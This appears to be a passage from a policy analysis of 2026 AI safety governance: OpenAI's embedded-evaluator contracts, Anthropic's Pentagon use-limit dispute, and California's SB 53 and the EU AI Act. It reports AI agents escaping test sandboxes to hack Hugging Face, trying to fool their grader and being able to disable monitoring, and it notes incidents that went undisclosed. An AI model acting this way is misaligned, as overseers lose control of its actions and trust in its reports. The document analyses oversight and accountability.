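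Both accounts could be largely true, because someone can do the job they were given and still break a rule about how to do it, especially in a hurried investigation. If OpenAI's managers had accepted informal messages in the summer and enforced the written policy in the autumn, the case would resemble Klein's example of a firm that breaks an informal understanding by insisting on a contract's written terms. But if the researchers knew the rule and hid their messages to get around it, OpenAI would have had good reason to stop trusting them. The disappearing messages might have shown which of these happened.

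The secrecy could affect staff who did nothing wrong. The three researchers fear that the company's communications about their dismissals have discouraged open disagreement about safety. An employee who doesn't know what the researchers did can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe, and may avoid even permitted ones. OpenAI could reduce this risk without revealing secrets by publishing the rule and an invented example of a breach.

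### From a pledge to signed agreements

On 12 September, Altman matched a pledge from Anthropic by promising outside evaluators employee-level access. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. One principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before an assessor published them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). In October, during the dispute over the dismissals, OpenAI said it was finalising the contracts.

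OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November that the company had signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo and Transluce, which both study how AI models behave, have published many of the terms of their agreements.

| Term | Transluce | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Six weeks from early December | Four months, with a team of six |
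| Question | Do OpenAI's internal tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating? | Could models covertly work against their developer, and would its safeguards notice? |
| Access | A few models, at least one of them used only inside OpenAI; selected tests and records | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Publication | One report, with nothing about models used only inside OpenAI | Two reports; nothing learned from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
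| Redaction | OpenAI can request cuts to intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI can request cuts to confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Openness about limits | Can report which requests for access OpenAI refused and how redactions affected its conclusions | Can explain how redactions or a refusal to confirm something affected its conclusions |

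Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* adds that Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Disputes go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can go directly to the committee if necessary.

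Transluce's published terms include no penalty for either side and no rule on whether OpenAI could end the pilot early. If OpenAI refused to cooperate, Transluce's main remedies would be to complain to the committee and tell the public. These may deter an obvious refusal, but they would do little to stop staff from giving slow or unhelpful answers.

The terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, notes that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with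 that employee. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators, since nobody had forced OpenAI to invite any. But he noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its White House commitments and did not mention Altman's pledge. He thinks the programme may well satisfy those commitments, which require less than the pledge. Overlapping promises create a risk that a company will meet the weaker one and let people forget the stronger.

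Goodfire's role differs from that of the other three. It will analyse the inner workings of OpenAI's models, mainly to help the company's own researchers improve safety, and will publish some findings. This looks like contract work to Mowshowitz. It could still make the models safer, but the public should not count it as an independent check.

The summer's arrangement relied on goodwill and the new agreements are formal, but this is not a simple case of crowding out. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It will choose its own priorities within that run and have access to training records, intermediate versions of the model and logs from OpenAI's monitoring. The formal agreement should therefore let METR investigate the causes of the agents' behaviour in training, which were mostly out of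 scope in August, and spend more than six days doing so. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a second assessment, of the company's monitoring system.

Other terms have become tighter. METR could describe in detail the behaviour of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, about 95% of which were running a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. If Transluce found similar behaviour in a model used only inside OpenAI, the safety committee would receive the result, but Transluce could not publish it. Companies now reserve some of their most capable models for internal use, so this restriction could keep the most important findings from the public.

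The change may also have little to do with lost goodwill. A company can tolerate loose arrangements more easily with three visitors for six days than with several teams for months, and the risk of leaks grows with the number of people. A better test will come in early 2027, when OpenAI and Transluce plan to start a broader assessment with deeper access. If OpenAI widens access as it gets to know the evaluators, the pilot will have worked like the braided contracts that Gilson and colleagues describe, in which formal exchanges of information help partners learn whether to trust each other. If the restrictions stay the same after a successful pilot, OpenAI's claim that it needs time to build relationships will be less convincing.

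### Testing agreements with governments

AI developers also let government bodies test their models, mainly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company as one of the first to sign voluntary agreements with them. The full agreements do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot compare their rules on publication or termination with those in Transluce's agreement. Transluce's agreement is more transparent in this respect, even though the government bodies are publicly accountable.

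A nonprofit evaluator can do less than a government if a developer stops cooperating. A nonprofit that loses access to OpenAI loses much of its work, and its strongest response is to publish a complaint. A government can pass a law or refuse to buy the company's products. In the relational-contract model, this gives the developer a worse fallback with a government tester, so it has more reason to cooperate even if the written agreement is weak.

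That power might also make staff less candid. An engineer may talk more openly to a METR researcher than to an official whose colleagues could later investigate the company. The confidentiality rules in the June 2026 executive order address part of this problem. But protecting trade secrets does not stop the government from using an admission against the company. A government that mainly wants early warnings could promise not to base penalties on what staff volunteer during testing, with an exception for deliberate concealment.

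Government testers can also handle information a company could not safely give a nonprofit, such as classified intelligence about attackers. Nonprofits can speak more freely to the public about what they find. It would make sense for a developer to use both and let them compare findings, if its agreements allow that.

### Terms that encourage or discourage candour

Several of the new terms are coordination clauses, which help the two sides work together. They include a named contact, a procedure for requesting more data and a route for settling disputes. In August, METR received a nearly complete set of transcripts only on its third visit, after it had pointed out gaps in the earlier set, and an agreed procedure might have got it the data sooner. Coordination clauses should do little harm to trust because they do not imply that either side expects the other to cheat. They resemble the reporting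 clauses in the legal disputes that Malhotra and Lumineau studied, which were associated with a greater willingness to keep working together.

Allowing time to fix problems before publication also helps with coordination, because OpenAI has less reason to hide a security flaw if it can repair the flaw before attackers read about it. This period needs a firm end date, though, or the company could use it to postpone an embarrassing report indefinitely.

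The list of approved employees is a control clause with mixed effects. Staff on the list may become more candid because they have clear permission to talk, which Korbak thought his job gave him. Anyone else who approaches Apollo has to accept that OpenAI will find out. Von Arx says employees "help you find your blind spots", and the most useful warning could easily come from someone managers did not think to approve. If employees who aren't on the list stay silent, the clause will have crowded out warnings they would otherwise have volunteered.

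The rule on confirming employees' statements could strengthen or weaken trust. It prevents a careless remark from appearing in a public report as established fact, which may reassure both the speaker and the company. But to get confirmation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it heard, and in a small team that could be enough to identify the source. Apollo could protect its sources by submitting several claims on a subject together, without names. OpenAI could help by promising not to punish staff for good-faith conversations with approved assessors on agreed subjects. After the October dismissals, such a promise would probably do more for candour than any other single clause, but Transluce's published terms don't contain one.

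OpenAI needs some control over what outside assessors publish, because its training methods are valuable and details of its models' weaknesses could help attackers. But OpenAI has argued that these assessors provide "additional protections against self-confirmation", the risk that a company's tests confirm what it already believes. A company that could cut anything it disliked would lose this benefit. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI cannot cut a finding just because it is unfavourable. No outsider can check OpenAI's motives, so this rule would mean little without Apollo's right to tell readers when redactions have weakened its evidence.

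Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement. It is a control clause that binds the company rather than the evaluator. Kessler and Leider's experiments suggest that people accept restrictions more readily when both sides are bound. The right also burdens an honest company very little, since OpenAI can still protect a secret as long as readers know that something is missing.

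A longer agreement, like the one that protected Fisher Body, could ease the pressure that METR felt to protect its relationship with OpenAI. The agreement would work best if OpenAI could end it only for a stated reason, such as a security breach, and had to publish that reason. Public or pooled industry funding would help less, because METR and Transluce already refuse payment and what they need from OpenAI is access.

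## Anthropic's use limits in its US Defense Department contract

Anthropic was the weaker party when it limited what the US Defense Department could do with its Claude models, whereas OpenAI is the stronger party in its agreements with outside evaluators. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop two of the limits, and the government responded by trying to cut it off from all federal work and from every military contractor. The lawsuits that followed are about that response, and no one has asked a judge to enforce the limits themselves.

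### The limits and the demand to remove them

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through the contractor Palantir, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). In July 2025, the Defense Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's policy for military users allowed some uses that its commercial policy did not, such as offensive cyber operations. But it ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control.

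The same court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls this policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see how the department used Claude, so it still had to trust the department to respect the written limits.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the department discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a department AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract, which left the negotiators little room to compromise.

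Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label intended mainly for foreign spies, terrorists and others who might sabotage military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

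Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the official whose memo justified the designation, emailed Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

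### Where the litigation stands

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | One designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors | The other designation, under a 2018 law on supply chain security |
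| Ruling | Mostly for Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government, by 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |
| Was the department's distrust a good enough reason? | No. The government gave no real basis for expecting sabotage and was punishing criticism | Yes. The department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk |

By the time of the California ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Judge Katsas accepted a version of that argument in the appeals court, writing that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing military functions (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called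 the supply chain risk designation "a spectacular overreach" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three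 major cases since 2018.

### A condition of supply or a veto

Anthropic presented the limits as a statement of what its product could safely do. Amodei told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On surveillance, he argued instead that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic later said that its exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas", not operational decisions. It had offered contract wording that disclaimed any authority over operations, and it repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers.

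Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals case. AFPI's Joel Thayer makes Hegseth's argument more calmly, saying that a company can refuse the military's business but cannot become embedded in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Elected governments, unlike suppliers, answer to voters for how they fight.

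Part of the disagreement is about who interprets the clause. Suppose an officer approves an area and a drone then picks its own targets within it. A ban on "lethal autonomous warfare" might or might not cover this, and whoever decides has some influence over the operation. Anthropic could not see the operation, so in practice the department would decide. But the department could still worry about what Anthropic would do if it later found out and disagreed.

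An offer of flexibility seems to have made this worse. According to Michael's court declaration, Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a limit. Anthropic may have meant this escape clause as a concession, but Michael took it to mean that the military would need a company's permission in the middle of an operation. His memo called it "an approval role in the operational decision chain", and the California court found no other basis for that claim.

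The department also had fears that the clause did not address. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a battle. Anthropic showed that it could not reach a model once the department had installed it, and the government stopped relying on Michael's claim in the California case. It argued instead that Anthropic could secretly build its moral views into a future model, whatever the contract said. The department tests each new model before using it, but may not detect a hidden behaviour. Accepting "all lawful uses" would not have removed this fear, because the term concerned the department's use of the models rather than their training.

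### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Hegseth's January order applied to every AI contract, so OpenAI's presumably permits "any lawful use" or something similar. Such a term sets no limit of the company's own. If Congress or the department's lawyers allow a new kind of surveillance, the contract allows it too. That would satisfy Thayer, because officials and legislators would set the limits, but not Anthropic, which objected that the law has fallen behind the technology.

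OpenAI and the department had reportedly also agreed on a "safety layer". In a memo to Anthropic's staff on 27 February, Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater". His verdict is weak evidence about the safeguard because he was a rival writing within hours of the government's announcements, and he apologised for the memo after it leaked.

In principle, a technical safeguard could be stronger than Anthropic's clause, because software can block a forbidden use that the supplier would never hear about. However, an effective safeguard would also let a company's software block a military request, which is what the department said it feared from Anthropic. If the department accepted such a safeguard from OpenAI, its objection to Anthropic was more about who controlled the limit, or whom it trusted, than about having limits. A safeguard that could block only illegal uses would add enforcement but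 no new restriction.

### Whether the clause destroyed trust

The limits were in place for most of the relationship without causing trouble. During that time, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and Anthropic received only positive feedback from its government customers about Claude's performance. If the limits had signalled distrust, they should have damaged the relationship earlier. The department then changed its policy. It wanted to use Claude more widely and had decided that no supplier should set limits beyond those in the law.

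The clause still mattered, because if Anthropic had never asked for limits, it would have had nothing to refuse. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk first rose when Anthropic "insisted on terms of service that would constrain" the department beyond the law. But he also blamed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He wrote the memo three days after Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment, so it may not reflect their original reasons.

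Judge Lin, who heard the California case, concluded that public criticism turned a contract dispute into a punishment. She found no mention of a supply chain risk in the records until the argument had become public, while the private negotiations stayed respectful throughout. The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. That is hard to reconcile with Michael's email of 4 March, which shows him close to a deal with a company he had just described as an unacceptable threat.

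This evidence suggests that the clause exposed a disagreement about who should set limits on military AI, and that the public argument then destroyed much of the remaining trust. It is not a clear case of crowding out. Anthropic kept cooperating voluntarily. In April, it briefed officials on its new Mythos model before releasing it outside the company, and it put substantial resources into securing critical software at no cost to national security customers. This is only modest evidence of goodwill, because Anthropic also had commercial and legal reasons to look helpful.

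The dispute may have made others in the industry less candid. The government cited an Anthropic executive's question to a military software supplier about Claude's use in an operation. Scientific American noted that Anthropic disputed that the question was a sign of disapproval, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection. If the government can later treat a question as evidence of hostility, suppliers will ask fewer questions, including about whether a model is working safely. In a brief to the California court, 38 people who work on AI warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks.

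### What a contract right is worth against a government

An ordinary customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere. If the government had done only that, Anthropic would have lost at most the $200 million agreement and some related work. Anthropic estimated that the government's full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the agreement's maximum value. Anthropic made this estimate for a lawsuit, but even if it was considerably exaggerated, the loss would still exceed the value of the agreement. In the relational-contract model's terms, the government could make Anthropic's fallback far worse than the loss of one customer.

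Some of the pressure did not depend on legal authority. The government's lawyer admitted in March that Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic had "absolutely no legal effect at all". By then, more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns about the risks of working with it, and some customers had ended their contracts.

The courts gave Anthropic partial protection. Seventeen days after Anthropic sued, the California court blocked the measures it was reviewing. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation, describing the harm as a "relatively contained risk" to one company and citing the active military conflict. A supplier that relies on a contract right in wartime should expect judges to give the government more leeway than they would give a private customer.

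Even a complete victory would not restore the limits, because both sides agree that the department may stop using Claude and buy from a company that accepts all lawful uses. The clause therefore gave Anthropic a way to keep Claude out of two activities, but it could not stop the government from pursuing them with another company's product. The Americans whom the surveillance limit was meant to protect were not parties to the contract and would probably never have learned of a breach.

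Anthropic had some bargaining power. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and in his announcement he demanded up to six more months of service. But he told Anthropic that the department had "many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised such concerns. The department would have found it much harder to punish Anthropic if those vendors had all insisted on the same two limits.

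Anthropic held out against the Pentagon anyway, in the same week that it dropped the promise to pause from its safety framework. It more likely kept one commitment and dropped the other because of what it stood to lose than because of the contract, which gave it no protection against the threats. Refusing the Pentagon meant losing revenue, while a long pause could have made Anthropic fall behind the leading developers.

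### What different wording might have changed

A vaguer term might have delayed the dispute, but Anthropic would have lost most of the limit. Anthropic described its original policy as "broad restrictions that would have prohibited" the two uses, which suggests that the policy may not have singled them out. Negotiation reduced these restrictions to two named exceptions, which are easier to portray as a challenge to the military's authority. Both sides could have agreed to a phrase such as "responsible use," and Anthropic would have kept the customer. But deliberate vagueness protects a party only if that party can act on its own interpretation, and Anthropic could not see what the department was doing. The department would have interpreted the phrase for itself.

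A dispute procedure looks more promising if it keeps the company out of live operations. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons partly on technical grounds, so the contract could have ended that limit once a joint group of engineers found that a model met an agreed standard of reliability. The department would then have needed a test result rather than the company's permission. Testing would not work for surveillance, because a more reliable model would not address Anthropic's complaint that the law is out of date. For that limit, the parties could have agreed to refer new types of use to senior officials and executives before deployment, with a deadline for an answer.

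The contract could also have set out how the two sides would separate if they still disagreed, with a fixed handover period and a promise that neither would penalise the other for leaving. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* observes that the government did not simply wind down the relationship. An exit clause would have made a normal separation easier and given Anthropic another argument in court, although it could not have bound a president determined to punish the company as a warning to others.

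A rule requiring both sides to keep disputes confidential would have addressed what Judge Lin saw as the trigger, but it would also have kept the public from learning that the government wanted no contractual limit on AI surveillance beyond existing law.

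## Company safety pledges backed by law in California and the European Union

California and the European Union have given public authorities the power to punish developers that break promises, whereas in the Pentagon dispute a government punished a company for insisting on one. Companies in both places still write their own safety frameworks, but California leaves nearly all the content to the company, while the EU sets much of it. This difference affects whether the threat of a fine encourages companies to promise less.

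### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and is the first US state law aimed specifically at the safety of the most advanced AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets out what such a company must do:

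1. Write a safety framework that covers ten topics, including how it defines dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages risks from models it uses internally.
2. Publish the framework and comply with it.
3. Review it at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.
4. Publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators took part.
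5. Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any risk assessment on internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.
6. Report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone could soon die or be seriously injured.

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about such risks and about compliance with the framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

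The state attorney general enforces these duties. According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, a company that fails to publish a required document, makes a banned statement or breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable without making them more precise. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A company could comply by publishing a framework that promises very little and then following it. Stelling and colleagues wanted companies to explain changes to their frameworks publicly, and the 30-day rule requires this, but it does not stop a company from weakening its framework.

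Legislators also softened the bill before it passed. The amendments listed in another California Legislature analysis cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exception, made risk assessments of internal models confidential and required some kinds of incident to be reported only if they cause actual harm.

The last of these changes mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Nobody died or was injured, so most of the law's definitions of a critical safety incident did not apply. One definition requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, except in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats OpenAI's test as falling within that exception. This is debatable, because the test measured hacking,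 not deception, and METR found that the agents were looking for ways to fool their grader. Even if the exception did not apply, the state would have had to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI disclosed the break-in even though the law may not have required it.

SB 53 protects certain employees who report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to deal with it. Those recipients do not include outside evaluators, so the law would not obviously protect an employee in the position of Tomek Korbak, whose dispute with OpenAI concerned what he told METR.

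### How the EU's voluntary code works

The EU starts from binding duties. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk, secure the models and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such risk in models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold (DLA Piper, 2025). The duties are broad, so a developer could reasonably wonder how much testing is enough.

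The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies must obey the Act but can choose whether to sign the Code. A signatory to the Code's safety chapter writes its own framework, as in California, but has much less freedom over the contents. It must consider at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It must set measurable levels of risk, decide which ones it will accept, and not go ahead with a model whose risk is unacceptable. It must also send the Commission a report on each model and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators. It must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if nobody was hurt.

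Signing the Code makes it easier for a company to show that it complies with the Act. The Commission said it would focus on whether signatories were following the Code, and that it might take their commitments into account when setting fines. It also promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith. A company that doesn't sign has to prove its compliance another way and can expect more requests for information.

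Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code. Meta declined, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and xAI are both still bound by the Act.

For the first year, the Commission had no power to penalise developers of these models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their developers, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*.

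| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what the framework promises | The company, on ten required topics | The company, within limits set by the Code if it has signed |
| Who enforces it | The state attorney general | The European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| If a company breaks its own framework | It has violated SB 53 | It may have violated the AI Act, but the Commission must show this |

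The EU has in effect combined a precise Code that nobody can enforce directly with a vaguer law that the Commission can enforce. Companies get clear instructions, and the Commission can still act on a danger that the Code's drafters did not foresee.

Signing does not guarantee lenient treatment. On 4 December 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, both signatories, as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission may face the same difficulty as California, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers think this exemption covers these tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026).

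### California's complaint against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. He brought the case under two older laws and made no separate claim under SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other law covers public nuisances, meaning interference with rights that a community shares (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

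The introduction to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* paraphrases OpenAI's safety assurances and contrasts them with what the state believes happened.

| What OpenAI told the public, according to the state | What the state alleges |
|---|---|
| It ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight | It ignored or missed signs, weeks earlier, that agents had escaped |
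| It monitored its models robustly | It learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack |
| It tested models in sandboxes secure enough to contain them | Hundreds of agents reached the internet and attacked another company |
| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | It removed protections during experiments and broke its own internal policies |

The allegation that these assurances misled people fits best under the Unfair Competition Law. The nuisance claim depends on what OpenAI did, so the state could have brought it even if OpenAI had said nothing about safety. A company that responds to the case by promising less would reduce only its risk of being sued for misleading people.

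The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and up to $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The total would depend on what the court counted as a violation. In a hypothetical case with 20 misleading statements and a million customers who relied on them, the maximum would be $100,000 if the court counted each statement, or $5 billion if it counted each customer. A court would be very unlikely to award $5 billion, but the older law could still cost OpenAI more than SB 53 would.

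OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI had been open about the incident, published detailed technical and independent reports, and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). These steps came after the break-in, so they do not rebut the claim that OpenAI's earlier assurances were false. No court has yet ruled on that claim.

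The dispute over evidence bears directly on whether enforcement makes companies less candid. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state regards this as obstruction. METR, which could not compel or penalise anyone, had received the agents' transcripts and detailed answers from staff.

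If the state's account is right, OpenAI was much more open with METR, which could not punish it, than with the state. The subpoenas may not have destroyed any goodwill, since a company's lawyers normally limit what they give to someone who may sue, and OpenAI had the right to cut confidential facts from METR's public report. Either way, a state investigator who needs to know what went wrong gets less information.

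Bonta also used OpenAI's voluntary disclosures against it. Boone notes that Bonta cited the company's October report that agents inside OpenAI could disable monitoring, and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A cautious company might decide to publish less, but the state also objects to what OpenAI left out. By Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

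### How consumer law reaches a voluntary promise

Kelley Drye's argument about the 2023 White House commitments applies to any public safety assurance. A regulator can sue if the assurance would mislead consumers, even though the company did not have to make it.

Consumer law is strictest about specific descriptions of what a company does now, which are also among the most useful things a company can tell the public. A regulator can check a claim such as "We test our models in isolated environments" against the company's records. "We will pause if the risk is too high" is harder to challenge, because a company that meant it at the time and later changed its mind openly has not necessarily deceived anyone. "We care about safety" is usually too general to prove false.

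The US Federal Trade Commission is using similar powers. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models.

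The commission is investigating both companies and has not established that either misled anyone. If one of them settled, the commission could write specific safety duties into a formal order and seek fines if the company broke it. A loose public assurance could then become a precise, enforceable clause that the company would never have volunteered.

Some states have also taken legal action against individuals. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, alleging that they marketed ChatGPT as safe while it gave users dangerous advice, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The Florida Attorney General wants to hold Altman personally liable. That risk gives an executive a stronger reason than the company has to speak only in general terms.

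### Whether liability makes companies promise less

The three kinds of law should affect promises differently. Suppose a company's lawyers see a 10% chance that a court will find it in breach of a particular promise. Under SB 53, the expected penalty for one violation is at most $100,000, which is too little to matter much to a company with over $500 million in revenue. In the EU, a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, for an expected cost of up to €60 million, which is enough to influence what it writes. But the AI Act's duties apply whatever a developer's framework contains, so a developer can avoid promising more than the Act requires but can't escape those duties by promising less.

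Consumer law gives companies a stronger reason to say less, because a deception claim depends on what the company said and the penalty could be large. SB 53 and the AI Act partly counteract this by requiring companies to publish or report information they might prefer to keep private.

As these laws arrived, five leading developers expanded their safety frameworks, publishing fuller versions by summer 2026. But four of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had also weakened or dropped promises to pause, as KQED reports from the Future of Life Institute's safety index. Those promises could have cost the companies more than any others. Legal caution would produce this pattern, but so would competition.

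The timing suggests that competition mattered more. Anthropic widened the escape clause in its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, almost a year before California's governor signed SB 53. The general promise to pause that Anthropic dropped in February 2026 was not in the document it had written to comply with SB 53.

Anthropic put its legal duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, published on 19 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that it was the first major AI company to set out a plan for complying with California's AI safety law. Anthropic says the framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI; and loss of control. The framework also describes how the company tests for these dangers, protects its model weights and responds to incidents.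 Much of it grew out of practices Anthropic already followed under its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* says the company uses other documents where legal requirements go further than the policy or differ from it, because it wants to keep the policy focused on its most important measures against catastrophic risk.

One advantage of keeping a safety roadmap separate from an SB 53 framework is that a company can make promises it wants to keep but is not sure it can. Anthropic has postponed one of its roadmap goals and retired another. If these goals had been binding terms of its SB 53 framework, Anthropic might have risked a penalty for each one it missed. It might then have tried harder to meet them, but it could just as easily have set easier goals or none.

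The disadvantage is that a company can keep its most demanding promises in the document that is easier to abandon. Readers may also overestimate how much California enforces, since Anthropic's legal duty to comply covers only the framework it publishes under the state's law, not all of its safety policies.

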